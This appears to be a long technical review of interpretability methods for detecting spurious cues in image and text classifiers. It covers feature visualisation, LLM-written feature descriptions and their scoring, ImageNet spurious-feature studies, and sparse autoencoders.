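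Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered network. They visualised each class's output unit, fed the synthesised image back into the network, and compared its activations in every layer with those of real photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthesised cat were about as different from those for real cats as the activations for a photograph from another class were, and they became more similar only in the last third. Deep features sit just before the output units, so the network probably processes their visualisations differently from real photographs too.

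Feature visualisation is also limited mathematically, because it approximates the input at which a function is highest, and this reveals little about the function elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, someone who knows only a unit's highest and lowest points can't guarantee a better prediction of its response to a new image than the middle of its range, which may be off by half the range. They recommend using feature visualisation to explore, not to confirm. That suits a search for shortcuts, where a picture full of ripples is a good reason to test whether the model relies on water.

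### Can people predict the model from its features?

In the test mentioned earlier, the annotators also saw synthesised images for five features, and had to guess from them which of three photographs the model would score highest for an unnamed class. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Wong and colleagues repeatedly drew the five features at random from those with a substantial weight. One photograph came from the top 0.01% of the layer's ranking for the class, one from between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one from between the 90th and 95th.

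| Tasks | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Correct photograph belongs to the class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Correct photograph belongs to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

The last row is the most informative because it covers cases where the photograph the model ranked highest showed something other than the object. An annotator who had only identified the object would do badly here. With the sparse layer, annotators still chose the model's top-ranked photograph 57.3% of the time, so they must have learned something about the model itself.

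However, the network was adversarially trained, which made its visualisations easier to read than an ordinary network's. The 63.0% is therefore probably too optimistic for most networks that someone would want to inspect. Annotators also only had to choose the photograph that looked most like five patterns, without naming any cue, which is easier than noticing that one of the patterns is a background.

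### Word clouds

For text, Wong and colleagues applied LIME to the feature on every sentence in the validation set, with words in place of patches. They then averaged each word's weight over all the places where it occurs:

$$\bar{w}(v) = \frac{1}{K_v} \sum_{\text{occurrences of } v} w,$$

where $K_v$ is the number of times word $v$ appears. The 30 words with the largest averages go into a word cloud. Since a feature can be negative as well as positive, it gets one cloud for the words that raise it and another for the words that lower it.

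The word clouds for the film review classifier show why it helps to read the sparse layer. The sparse layer's top features for positive reviews responded to words of praise. In the dense layer, the second most heavily weighted feature for positive reviews responded to negative words, which would be confusing on its own.

Ranking words by their average weight can mislead because the procedure sets no minimum number of occurrences. A word that appears once with a weight of 0.9 ranks above a word that appears 200 times with an average of 0.6. Averaging also ignores context. If "funny" raises a feature in most reviews but lowers it after "not", the cloud shows only the average. The procedure also produces a cloud for a feature that tracks sentence length or word order, even though such a feature has no typical words.

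### Identity words in two comment classifiers

Wong and colleagues used word clouds to examine two versions of BERT that classify comments as toxic or harmless. Other researchers had already found that the first, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity, but they needed comments labelled by the group mentioned to do so. With a sparse layer, the bias was visible in the word clouds. Words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the words for features that detect toxicity. With the dense layer, they made up only 7.5%, even across the ten most heavily weighted features.

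The second classifier, Debiased-BERT, had been trained in a way meant to remove this bias. Identity words were no longer prominent in its clouds for toxicity, but they made up 43% of the clouds for *non-toxicity*. This suggested that the model had reversed the shortcut and now associated mentions of a religion with harmless comments.

A word cloud alone can't establish what a feature responds to, so Wong and colleagues ran the test described earlier. Appending "christianity" to toxic comments made the sparse version of the model classify 74.4% of them as harmless, and the original version 62.2%.

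The test supports this reading of the clouds, but the size of the effect is less certain. A comment counts as toxic if its score is above 0.5, and the three examples that Wong and colleagues print started at 0.51 or 0.52 and fell by 0.03 to 0.06. If many of the comments started this close to the threshold, a small drop would flip most of them, and the average change in score would be a better measure. They also don't report the effect of appending a neutral word, which might lower the score by diluting the insult. They chose comments that the sparse version had classified correctly, so the original model may have called a few of them harmless before the edit. The finding is still plausible, since the clouds predicted the direction of the change, and few people would have thought to check whether a debiased model lets through abuse that mentions a religion.

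### Descriptions written by language models

A person can read word clouds and image grids for 20 features, but not for the millions of latents in a large sparse autoencoder. The 2025 survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* credits Bills and colleagues with the approach that most researchers now build on. In 2023, they gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron in a smaller language model and had GPT-4 explain what the neuron responds to.

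*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a widely used open-source pipeline. It first records every feature's activations over 10 million *tokens*, the words and word pieces that a language model reads. For each feature, the pipeline gives the describing model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed after each passage, and the model returns a short description. For a feature that was active on words like "return", "retreat" and "regression", the model described these words as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal.

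The same procedure works on images. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), the describing model is given up to five of a feature's top samples, each an image with text, and completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". Adding heatmaps that show where the network attends typically raised the descriptions' F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by about 0.2. A plausible reason is that a photograph contains many things the feature doesn't respond to.

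The choice of examples affects a model's description of a feature as much as it affects a person's. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the top passages were concise but too narrow, and failed on weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range gave better coverage, but sometimes made the descriptions too vague to be useful. A common compromise is to mix the two. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave the describing model up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range.

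Free-text descriptions can also use different phrases for the same pattern. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with a small structured language, and reports that the resulting descriptions are as accurate as ordinary prose but shorter and more consistent. Another recent method, the natural language autoencoder, describes a whole activation vector rather than individual features. One copy of the model turns the vector into text, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). This doesn't fit a sparse layer well, because the layer's weights belong to single features.

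### Scoring a description

A second language model usually checks the description on passages that the first model was not given. The three standard tests differ in what the second model has to predict.

| Test | What the scoring model sees | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The description and a passage | How active the feature is on each token |
| Detection | The description and a passage | Whether the feature is active anywhere in it |
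| Fuzzing | The description and a passage with marked tokens | Whether the marked tokens fit the description |

The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Detection and fuzzing scores measure how well the scoring model separates active from inactive examples, and they take much less compute. Scoring still accounts for most of the expense. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), describing 540 features cost about $5 and scoring the descriptions cost about $45.

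A single score can hide what is wrong with a description. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) uses four. *Clarity* measures whether text written from the description activates the feature. *Responsiveness* measures whether natural text that contains the concept activates it more than other text does, and *purity* measures whether strong activations occur only on that concept. *Faithfulness* measures whether turning the feature up makes the model write about the concept. One feature responded to "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the description was close enough to recognise real examples, but clarity was low because new sentences about belts didn't activate the feature. Many other descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity, so the features also responded to things the descriptions left out.

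When a shortcut is correlated with a class, a wrong description of a feature can still score well. Suppose a feature is active on every image in the Waterbirds training set with a water background and on no others, but the describing model calls it "waterbird". Of the 1,241 images with water, 1,057 show a waterbird, so the wrong description correctly predicts 85.2% of the active images. It also correctly predicts 98.4% of the inactive ones, since 3,498 of the 3,554 images without water show a landbird. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 91.8%. Someone who relied on that score would mistake a spurious feature for a core one. Testing the description on more data with the same correlation would not reveal the mistake.

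A high score shows that a description fits a feature, but not that the feature is part of anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as those for trained models. Most of the random models' features were easy to describe because they responded to only one or a few tokens.

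van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the describing model and the wording. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of sparse autoencoder did. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but the ten best-scoring features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, on every test except fuzzing. Fuzzing had a different weakness, since a feature's score could change a good deal when only the wording of its description changed. This is awkward because Paulo and colleagues had found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69. For a person who wants to know what 20 particular features do, the instability of individual scores matters more than the stable average.

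The test data can themselves contain a shortcut. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. The active examples were 17 tokens long, and 91.3% had their strongest activation at the centre token. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the centre token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and the rule scored 0.880 when the marks on inactive examples were placed at random. The language models rarely followed the centre mark in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer, so there is little sign that they used it. Chen recommends reporting a description's score alongside the best score that a rule can get without the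 description.

### Agents that test their own descriptions

Newer systems do more than describe stored examples. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an agent that proposes competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts to tell them apart. This produced better results than writing a description in one step. The Waterbirds example calls for this kind of test, because an agent can request an image of a gull in a forest even if the dataset has hardly any.

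In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built an agent that finds the visual cues behind a model's score for an object. It looks at the highest-scoring images, forms a hypothesis, and generates or edits images to test it. A separate language model then writes prompts for new images of the object with and without the suspected cue. If the scores for the two sets don't differ enough, the agent revises its hypothesis. In one case, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by educational settings, then saw that the highest-scoring images showed children interacting with the bear. It also found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues applied the agent to model outputs, but the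 same procedure should work on a deep feature, which also gives each image a score.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 artificial models with known cues, where it outperformed versions that did not check their own conclusions. It did less well when the cue was unlikely, as with an apron detector that responded only to aprons worn by men, probably because the agent's language model is biased toward more likely cues. The agent also depends on an image generator that can draw the cue properly. In ten other models with two cues each, it found both cues 80% of the time when the model responded only to the two together, but only 20% of the time when either was enough. They think the agent stops looking once it has found one cue that works.

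## What has inspecting a few features per class found in ImageNet classifiers?

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and no labels for backgrounds or other cues, so nobody can measure worst-group accuracy on it without first guessing the cues. In three studies from 2021 to 2023, researchers had people inspect a few features per class and found hundreds of suspected cues, such as graffiti for freight cars and water for drakes. The studies used different methods of choosing features, different judges and different definitions of "spurious", so their counts are hard to compare directly.

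### Choosing the features

Wong and colleagues combined the features of a standard ResNet-50 with either its original dense decision layer or a sparse one. For each layer, they drew 1,000 random pairs of classes that both gave substantial weight to the same deep feature. Annotators saw the three images from each class with the highest values of that feature. This method excludes features that matter to only one class, which may partly explain why annotators most often named colours and shapes, which many classes share.

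In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi worked through one class at a time. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and ranked its deep features by their average contribution to the class score,

$$I_{cj} = w_{cj}\,\bar h_j^{(c)},$$

where $\bar h_j^{(c)}$ is the average of feature $j$ over the training images that the network assigns to class $c$. They kept the top five. These come from the network's own dense layer, so there is no replacement layer that might differ from the original, but five features may account for little of a dense layer's decision. In another adversarially trained ResNet-50, Wong and colleagues found that the ten features with the largest weights gave only 29.0% accuracy out of a full 61.2%.

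Ranking by the average also favours features that are active on most images of a class, so a cue that appears in a minority of them can rank low even if it has a large effect there. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found that a bird feeder, visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, is one such cue. Suppose a feeder feature adds 4 to the score on those images and nothing on the rest, while a feature for the bird's throat adds 1 on every image. The averages are 0.6 and 1, so the throat ranks higher. But the feeder's contribution has a variance of $0.15 \times 0.85 \times 4^2 \approx 2.0$, while the throat's has a variance of zero.

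Neuhaus and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. For each training image of class $c$, they listed the contributions $\psi_{cj}(x) = w_{cj}h_j(x)$ of all the deep features, then computed the principal directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of these lists. Component $l$ adds

$$\alpha_{cl}(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\, v_l^\top\big(\psi_c(x) - \bar\psi_c\big)$$

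to the class score, where $\bar\psi_c$ is the average list for the class. The score is exactly the sum of these terms plus a constant. Each component mixes many deep features, but we can still calculate exactly how much it contributes to a prediction.

Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 128 components with the most variance and synthesised an image for each, starting from plain grey. People then inspected the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied the analysis to Singla and Feizi's network, they found the bird feeder. The top five features by average contribution had not revealed it, because they responded to similar groups of hummingbird pictures.

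### Judging the features

Wong and colleagues asked five online annotators per task whether the six images shared a pattern, what the pattern was, and whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. The annotators answered the last question separately for each class, because a pattern such as water might be part of the object in one class and part of the background in another.

They could name a pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one, but they judged a smaller share of the named patterns spurious. The sparse layer may still have revealed as many spurious patterns or more. If the number of named patterns rose by a fifth, the number of spurious ones fell only if their share dropped by more than a sixth. The smaller share has at least two possible explanations: the sparse layer may rely more on the object, or the penalty may have removed background features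 that were correlated with object features. The second would make the layer less useful for finding shortcuts in the original network, and the study's results can't show which explanation is correct.

Singla and Feizi fairly object that annotators in this study weren't shown where in an image to look, even though six images may have several things in common. (They also write that the method can't analyse ordinary networks, which seems wrong, since the study used one.) In their own study, workers saw a feature's top five images, heat maps of the regions that activate the feature, and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly. In one case, the heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the feature responded to the wires.

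Neuhaus and colleagues had a machine learning researcher inspect the components, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A component counted as spurious only if its synthesised image showed mainly something other than the object, its top five training images all contained that thing, and the heat maps lay mostly off the object. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and a second person checked these and removed 15. Nobody rechecked the unmarked components, so the results omit any spurious cue the researcher missed.

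| | Wong and colleagues | *Salient ImageNet* | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inspected | One per pair of classes, 1,000 pairs per layer | 5 per class, 232 classes | 10 per class, 1,000 classes |
| Judges | Five online annotators | Five online workers | One researcher, then a second |
| Spurious if | In the surroundings | On a separate object or the background | The network's synthesised image shows mainly the cue |
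| Result | More patterns named with the sparse layer, smaller share spurious | 160 features in 93 classes | 322 features in 233 classes |

The search behind *Salient ImageNet* had covered all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them by the time Neuhaus and colleagues compared their method with it in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They attribute their lower count to stricter criteria, which is plausible because their method found more than the older one when they applied the looser criteria to the same network.

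In the original 232 classes, Singla and Feizi found spurious features at every rank from first to fifth, with more at the fourth and fifth. They suggest inspecting more than five features per class.

### Testing the cues on other networks

A person's judgement that a feature responds to water doesn't establish how much an ordinary network relies on water. To test this, Singla and Feizi turned each feature's heat map into a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, and added random noise $z$ to the marked region of the image:

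$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each pixel's noise by the mask's value at that pixel. At $\sigma = 0.25$ a person can still see what the picture shows. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes in clean images. Noise on any of the regions marked as spurious, such as the water, lowered this figure by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

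The drake is an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core region. This test is lenient because a class has several regions of each kind and only one pair has to meet the threshold. Averaged over classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. The masks used to place the noise are also soft and can cover part of the object.

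Neuhaus and colleagues used a more direct test, with real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. They call a cue *harmful* if it alone is enough to make a network predict the class. They built a test set, *Spurious ImageNet*, by choosing 100 of their spurious features and sorting the nine million photographs in OpenImages, another collection, by how strongly each feature responded. For each feature they kept 75 photographs in which two people agreed that the cue was present and the object absent, and which at least two of four networks still assigned to the class. For example, all four networks classified photographs of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a class for bees.

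A model's score on this dataset is the chance that it gives a random test photograph of the real object a higher class probability than a random photograph of the cue alone. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Training images | Score | Score with SpuFix | ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4%, 56.8% |
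| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8%, 84.8% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1%, 81.1% |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet, then the 1,000 classes | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0%, 85.9% |
| EVA-G | Mixed large collection | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8%, 89.8% |

The larger ImageNet has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and eucalyptus (a cue for koalas), which probably helps the network distinguish the cue from the object. The scores don't measure error rates in ordinary use, because a photograph was included only if it fooled two networks. The ResNet-50 in the first row was one of the four networks and also ranked the photographs, so the selection probably lowered its score.

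*SpuFix*, in the fourth column, is a correction that needs no retraining. It subtracts whatever the spurious components $S_c$ add to the score of class $c$:

$$s_c^{\text{fix}}(x) = s_c(x) - \sum_{l \in S_c} \max\big(\alpha_{cl}(x),\, 0\big).$$

To apply the correction to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in that network's weighted features that varies most closely with the spurious component across the class's training images. They then remove the positive part of the weighted features along that direction. The correction helps the ResNet-50 a lot and the other models only a little. One likely reason is that the components come from the ResNet-50, so they match its cues best.

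Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the problem lies mainly in the training set. The cues carry over from one network to another, but the networks trained only on the 1,000 classes range from 0.630 to 0.882, so the network and training method must matter too.

### Newer tests of vision transformers

More recent studies mostly examine vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), Kang, Anzaku and colleagues removed each of an image's 196 patches in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell. They divided the largest drop outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch is outside the box.

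The average ratio depended heavily on how a network was trained. On 26,317 images that three networks with the same architecture all classified correctly, it was 0.64 for a network trained on labels, 0.68 for MAE, which first learns to fill in missing parts of images, and 0.35 for DINO, which first learns from unlabelled images by matching its own outputs. But the classes with the highest ratios were nearly the same. Space bar, puck and ping-pong ball were the top three for every network, with averages between 2.6 and 5.0. Some individual images had high ratios because the network relied on a watermark.

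Two studies found the older cues again in the features of vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that a search of seven ImageNet classes with known spurious correlations found the critical cues, including graffiti for freight cars. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to identify spurious features without human judges. They trained a second network to imitate part of a transformer's computation using a few active features at a time, then measured how strongly each feature feeds into the class's feature. They define a feature as spurious if this connection is strong but the two features are rarely active together on images of the class. This rule picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

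The rule works for these examples because most hummingbird pictures have no feeder. It would fail for a cue that accompanies the object most of the time. If most pictures of drakes contain water and a network relied on it, the water feature would have a strong connection and frequent joint activity, so Chen and colleagues would call it "causal". They drew images from three datasets to reduce the bias of any one, but ducks are usually on water in photographs of all sorts.

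Searches that don't examine a model's internals also find such cues. *UNBOX* (2026) describes an audit that used generated images to show that a classifier recognised baseball players by outdoor sports scenery and daisies by the vegetation behind them.

### Models that answer questions about images

ImageNet classifiers must assign every image to one of 1,000 classes, with no option for "none of these". Labeling graffiti on a wall "freight car" is therefore weaker evidence of a spurious correlation than it seems. Multimodal language models, which take images and text, can answer "no" when asked whether an image contains a freight car, but they still make the same kind of mistake.

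*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models without inspecting any features. For each object, GPT-4 proposes 32 cues that often appear with it, and a filter removes unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly each cue is present. The researchers ask the model, in three wordings, whether it sees the object in the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked photographs. They do this separately for photographs with and without the object. The table gives the share of "yes" answers, averaged over the same 100 classes as in *Spurious ImageNet*.

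| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4% | 91.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6% | 72.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0% | 77.3% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

Hosseini and colleagues keep only the cue with the largest gap for each object, so these results are for the worst cues. Picking the largest of many gaps also exaggerates its size somewhat, though they report that the gaps exceed those from a random ranking. The models are small or fairly old. The newest, Qwen3.5 from February 2026, did no better than its predecessor on these classes, but the table gives little evidence of how the largest current models would do.

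Warning the models didn't solve the problem. On another set of ImageNet photographs, Qwen2-VL's gap in recognising objects that were present was 6.2 points with the plain question and 8.1 points when the prompt named the strongest cue. The vision encoder, which turns an image into features, seems to be part of the cause. Simple classifiers that Hosseini and colleagues trained on an encoder's features alone had an average gap of about 6 points. This suggests that inspecting the encoder's features could be useful for multimodal models too, although the language model may use those features differently from a classifier trained on them.

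*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), a much larger search by three of the researchers behind *Spurious ImageNet*, looked through billions of web images for ones in which a model reports an object that isn't there. Across 380 objects and three models, it found more than 19,000 clusters of similar images, about 950,000 images in total. One of the models reported fireboats in pictures of water cannons, much as ImageNet classifiers had done with water jets. It also reported leopards in pictures of beads, an error few people would have thought to test for. The reason may be that some beads are called leopard beads, although the beads in these pictures were of another kind.

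In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with mistakes instead of objects. They narrowed 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly down to 124 in which a specific cue was to blame, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. All 15 models they tested scored below chance on the original images. These scores overstate the models' weakness, because the set included only questions GPT-4o had got wrong, and models tend to share mistakes. On newly generated images with the same cues, the best model scored 51.5%, against 82.0% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

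### Are surroundings always spurious?

Wong and colleagues defined a spurious pattern as one in the object's surroundings because people can check this easily. This rule can mislabel a legitimate pattern in the surroundings as spurious, or miss a spurious pattern on the object itself.

An object's surroundings are sometimes the best evidence a model has for identifying it. Kang and colleagues point out that a ping-pong ball may fill only one of an image's 196 patches, so a model has to use the rest of the scene. The class "space bar" is an even clearer case. It tops their list for the network trained on labels, and it was one of three classes in *Salient ImageNet* for which workers judged all five features spurious. But ImageNet has nearly identical photographs of keyboards under "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard", so the fault seems to be with the labels more than the model. Some of the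 accuracy the ResNet-50 lost with SpuFix was in classes such as puck, where cropping had often removed the object from the test image, leaving only the surroundings to identify it.

A part of the object can also be a bad cue. Wong and colleagues traced one misclassification to a pattern of red tips and suggested adding photographs of maracas without red tips to the training data. The tips are presumably part of the maracas, so they would not have counted as spurious under the annotators' question. Bell and Wang describe a similar disagreement over texture. An animal's fur is part of the animal, but many researchers consider it a failure when a network recognises animals by fur and ignores their shape, because people rely more on shape.

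Neuhaus and colleagues use a better definition in this respect. They accept that people use context too, and treat a cue as a problem only when it is enough for the model to predict the class without the object. But this covers only false alarms. A model can also miss an object because its usual cue is absent, and testing on images that contain only the cue would not reveal this. Hosseini and colleagues found that Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as warehouses.

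Defining a spurious cue as one that fails on new data avoids the question of what belongs to the object, but Bell and Wang note that researchers rarely say which new data they mean. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so by the strictest standard every correlation is spurious. For example, a bird feeder makes a hummingbird more likely in photographs from the web, but it doesn't help predict one in images from a camera that always points at a feeder, because the feeder is in every image.

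Discouraging a model from using such cues can also make it perform worse overall. Yang and colleagues describe the cues in their collection as unreliable but not necessarily irrelevant. When they trained a small version of Qwen2.5-VL on generated images with misleading cues, its accuracy on cues it had not seen in training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by 14%. Some of that loss may be a side effect of the extra training, but Yang and colleagues think the model had been relying on these shortcuts to answer ordinary questions correctly.

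## What changes when the features come from a sparse autoencoder?

The ImageNet searches depended on a person recognising what a feature responds to, which is hard when one deep feature responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in an early image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a bird classifier had a deep feature that responded to both beaks and water, the feature's weight wouldn't show which of the two the classifier relied on.

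The most common explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. On this view, each concept is a *direction*, a pattern of values across many neurons, and the patterns overlap, so a single neuron is part of many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover these directions by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few *latents*, the entries of its learned dictionary.

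### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $h$ be the vector of deep features for one input. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use a common design, the top-$k$ SAE, which computes

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(\operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns $h$ into one number per latent. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative ones to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ then rebuilds the input from what is left. Its column $v_m$ is the direction of latent $m$. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise the squared reconstruction error,

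$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2,$$

and uses no labels. Movva and colleagues add a second term that revives "dead" latents, which would otherwise never activate. Other SAEs have no fixed $k$ and add a penalty on the sum of the activations, much as the lasso does with weights.

A sparse autoencoder usually has more latents than its input has dimensions. For example, *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms in models that detect hazards on construction sites, used four latents per input dimension and let 32 be active at a time. Because so few latents can be active for each input, training favours directions that recur across the data. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a single concept.

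### From latents to class scores

When the SAE reads the same vector as the decision layer, we can calculate exactly how much each latent adds to a class score. Let $e = h - \hat h$ be the reconstruction error, so that

$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_m z_m v_m + e.$$

Substituting this into the score $s_c = b_c + w_c \cdot h$, where $w_c$ lists the weights of class $c$, gives

$$s_c = \underbrace{b_c + w_c\cdot b_{\text{dec}}}_{\text{constant}} + \sum_m z_m\,(w_c\cdot v_m) + w_c\cdot e.$$

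Latent $m$ therefore contributes to each class score its activation times the dot product of its direction with that class's weights. Suppose a water latent has an activation of 3, and its dot product is 0.4 for "waterbird" and −0.4 for "landbird". It adds 1.2 to the waterbird score and subtracts 1.2 from the landbird score, which moves the gap between them by 2.4. The prediction depends only on the gaps between scores, so a latent that adds the same amount to every class has no effect, however large that amount is.

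Unlike the weights of a sparse decision layer, $w_c$ belongs to the original network, so a large contribution is a fact about that network.

The drawback is the last term, $w_c \cdot e$, which is not attributed to any latent. It can be large even when the SAE reconstructs most of the variance in $h$, because the training loss weights errors equally in all directions, and the class weights may point along a direction that the SAE reconstructs badly. A cue could then affect predictions without appearing in any latent. One can easily compute $w_c \cdot e$ on each image and check how much of the score it accounts for.

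When Stevens and colleagues edit a latent, they add $e$ back to the reconstructed vector, so the output changes only because of the edit. In a linear decision layer, setting latent $m$ to zero this way lowers the score by exactly $z_m(w_c \cdot v_m)$. This formula doesn't hold for an SAE on an earlier layer because the layers in between are not linear, so the latent's contribution has to be measured by experiment or approximated.

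### Predicting the label or moving the score

To choose which latents to read, we can rank them by how well they predict the label, which finds correlations in the data, or by how much they contribute to the model's score, which finds what the model uses. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, makes the same distinction. It defines a correlated attribute as one for which $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$ in the training data, and uses a separate causal analysis to find the subset of these attributes that the model exploits.

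The two rankings can disagree completely. Movva and colleagues measure how well a latent predicts the label by its *separation score*,

$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|,$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the latent is active and $Y$ is the label. Take a latent that is active on exactly the Waterbirds training images with water. Of those images, 85.2% show a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of the rest, so its separation score is 0.836. Yet if a classifier's weights are perpendicular to the latent's direction, the latent contributes nothing to its class scores.

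A latent can also contribute a lot while predicting the label poorly, for example when a cue strongly affects the score but appears in few images of the class. Chen and colleagues' rule selects latents with this combination, and it picked out graffiti for freight cars.

### HypotheSAEs

HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues, uses the label to rank latents. It starts from a set of labeled texts, such as headlines and their clicks. An existing language model converts each text into an *embedding*, a vector that represents its content, and an SAE learns a dictionary from these embeddings. A lasso regression then predicts the label from the latents and keeps a few of them. A language model describes each selected latent, and the description becomes a hypothesis about what predicts the label.

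Movva and colleagues prove a bound that justifies searching among latents when the goal is a description in words. If $\hat Z$ is 1 when a text fits the description, and $Y$ lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\big|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)\big| \;\le\; \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min\big(P(\hat Z = 0),\, P(Z=0)\big)}.$$

Precision is how often the latent is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the latent is active. If both are high and the latent is predictive, the description must be predictive too.

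A description can satisfy the bound and still name the wrong cue. If the water latent is again wrongly described as "waterbird", the description has 95.0% precision and 85.2% recall, so the two separation scores can differ by at most 0.20. They differ by 0.16, because the wrong description has a perfect score of 1.

On three real datasets, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three other methods. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more engagement, and those that asked the reader a direct question got less. In speeches to the US Congress, discussing illegal immigration predicted a Republican speaker, and criticising tax breaks for the wealthy predicted a Democrat. A classifier trained to predict party from these speeches could use such topics as shortcuts and misclassify a Democrat who talks about immigration.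 HypotheSAEs can't detect this because it doesn't examine classifiers.

Searching SAE latents also takes less compute than checking written hypotheses directly, because one pass through the SAE gives all the latents for a text, while direct checking takes a language model call for each text and hypothesis. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the regression step to account for variables the researcher already knows about. That would suit a second search, after the first has found the most obvious cue.

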